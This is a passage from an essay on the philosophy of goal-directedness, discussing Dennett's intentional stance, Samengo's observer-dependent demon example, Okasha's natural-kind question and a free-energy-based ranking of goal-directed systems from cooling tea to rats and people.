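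If goals are projections, biologists could stop mentioning them or keep them as a useful fiction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did neither, because he saw no sharp difference between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. He used the term "intentional stance" for treating something as having beliefs and desires, and thought the only question was whether doing so was useful. He argued that it often is for students of animal behaviour, because it suggests testable hypotheses. Okasha finds this perhaps a little optimistic, but thinks Dennett may be right that there is no sharp difference. Some cases can be clear even if others are borderline, and explaining *Portia*'s detours by planning would still be a mistake.

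Whether something meets Dennett's criterion depends on what we compare goal-based predictions with. MacDermott and colleagues, who based their measure on his idea, compare them with random guesses, so the marble does as well as the mouse. If we compare them with predictions from physics, the marble's supposed goal is useless, because the force on the marble is enough to predict where it will roll. The mouse's supposed goal is still useful, because nobody can calculate a mouse's path from its atoms. But a being that could do so would not need the mouse's goal either, and it seems odd that whether the mouse has a goal should depend on how well an observer can do physics.

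Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that observers create agents by deciding where to draw the agents' borders. When a system reaches the same end from many starting points, we can't tell from its final state where it started. The laws of physics don't destroy that information, so it must have moved outside the system. Samengo's example is an imaginary demon that guards a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules through from right to left, but never back, until all the gas is on the left. If we consider only the gas, it behaves as though it had the goal of shrinking into one chamber. If we include the demon, whose memory records where each molecule came from, no information has been lost and the goal disappears.

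Whether a system is goal-directed depends on where we draw its border, as the thermostat and its designers show. But once we have drawn the border, we can't choose the answer. Similarly, a train passenger's speed is zero relative to the seat and 100 km an hour relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Samengo partly accepts this, acknowledging that attributing a goal to a system can lead to bad predictions. For example, if the demon sometimes stops working, someone who believes that the gas has the goal of shrinking will predict its behavior wrongly at those times.

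Okasha's demand for an internal mechanism that all goal-directed processes share is harder to meet. He thinks that if goal representation turns out to be missing, or to pick out the wrong processes, we should conclude that goal-directed processes don't form a natural kind. A realist could still hold that "goal-directed" covers several real kinds, just as "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Holding a quantity at a set point may be one such kind, and choosing an action for its outcome another. The outcome devaluation test detects the second in rats, and its result doesn't depend on the observer's attitude toward them.

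### Grading goal-directedness

If there are several kinds of goal-directedness, it may be possible to rank them. One attempt uses the free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The theory describes an organism as having a model that predicts the signals it will receive. Its free energy, *F*, measures how badly the model is doing:

*F* = −log *P*(*o*) + *D*

Here *P*(*o*) is the probability the model assigns to the signals *o*, so the first term is large when the signals are surprising. *D* measures how far the organism's current estimate of what is causing the signals is from the best estimate its model allows. An animal that is unexpectedly hot can reduce *F* by revising its estimate, or by moving into the shade so that its temperature returns to the predicted value.

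Some organisms can also consider the consequences of different actions. According to the theory, they choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is the expected cost minus the information they expect to gain. Suppose one path has an expected cost of 5 units and teaches an animal nothing, while another has an expected cost of 6 but gives it information worth 3. The expected free energy is 5 for the first path and 3 for the second, so the animal takes the second.

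The ranking depends on how far ahead a system's model predicts and whether it covers the results of different actions. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature ranks lowest because it has no model of what would happen if it did something else. Natural selection also ranks low, which agrees with Mayr's view that it has no goals. A person who takes medicine to bring down a fever ranks high. A young starling that keeps to its heading for a set time would rank below a rat that stops pressing a lever because it now dislikes the reward.

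This ranking captures a real difference between the starling and the rat, but using it requires knowing which systems have such models. The mathematics of free energy can describe even the cup of tea, so a fitting description doesn't show that a system contains a model. We would still need experiments like those on the rats. Looking further into the future also doesn't explain where a goal comes from. In this theory, an animal seeks a comfortable temperature because it predicts that temperature, and something else has to explain why it predicts that temperature and not another.
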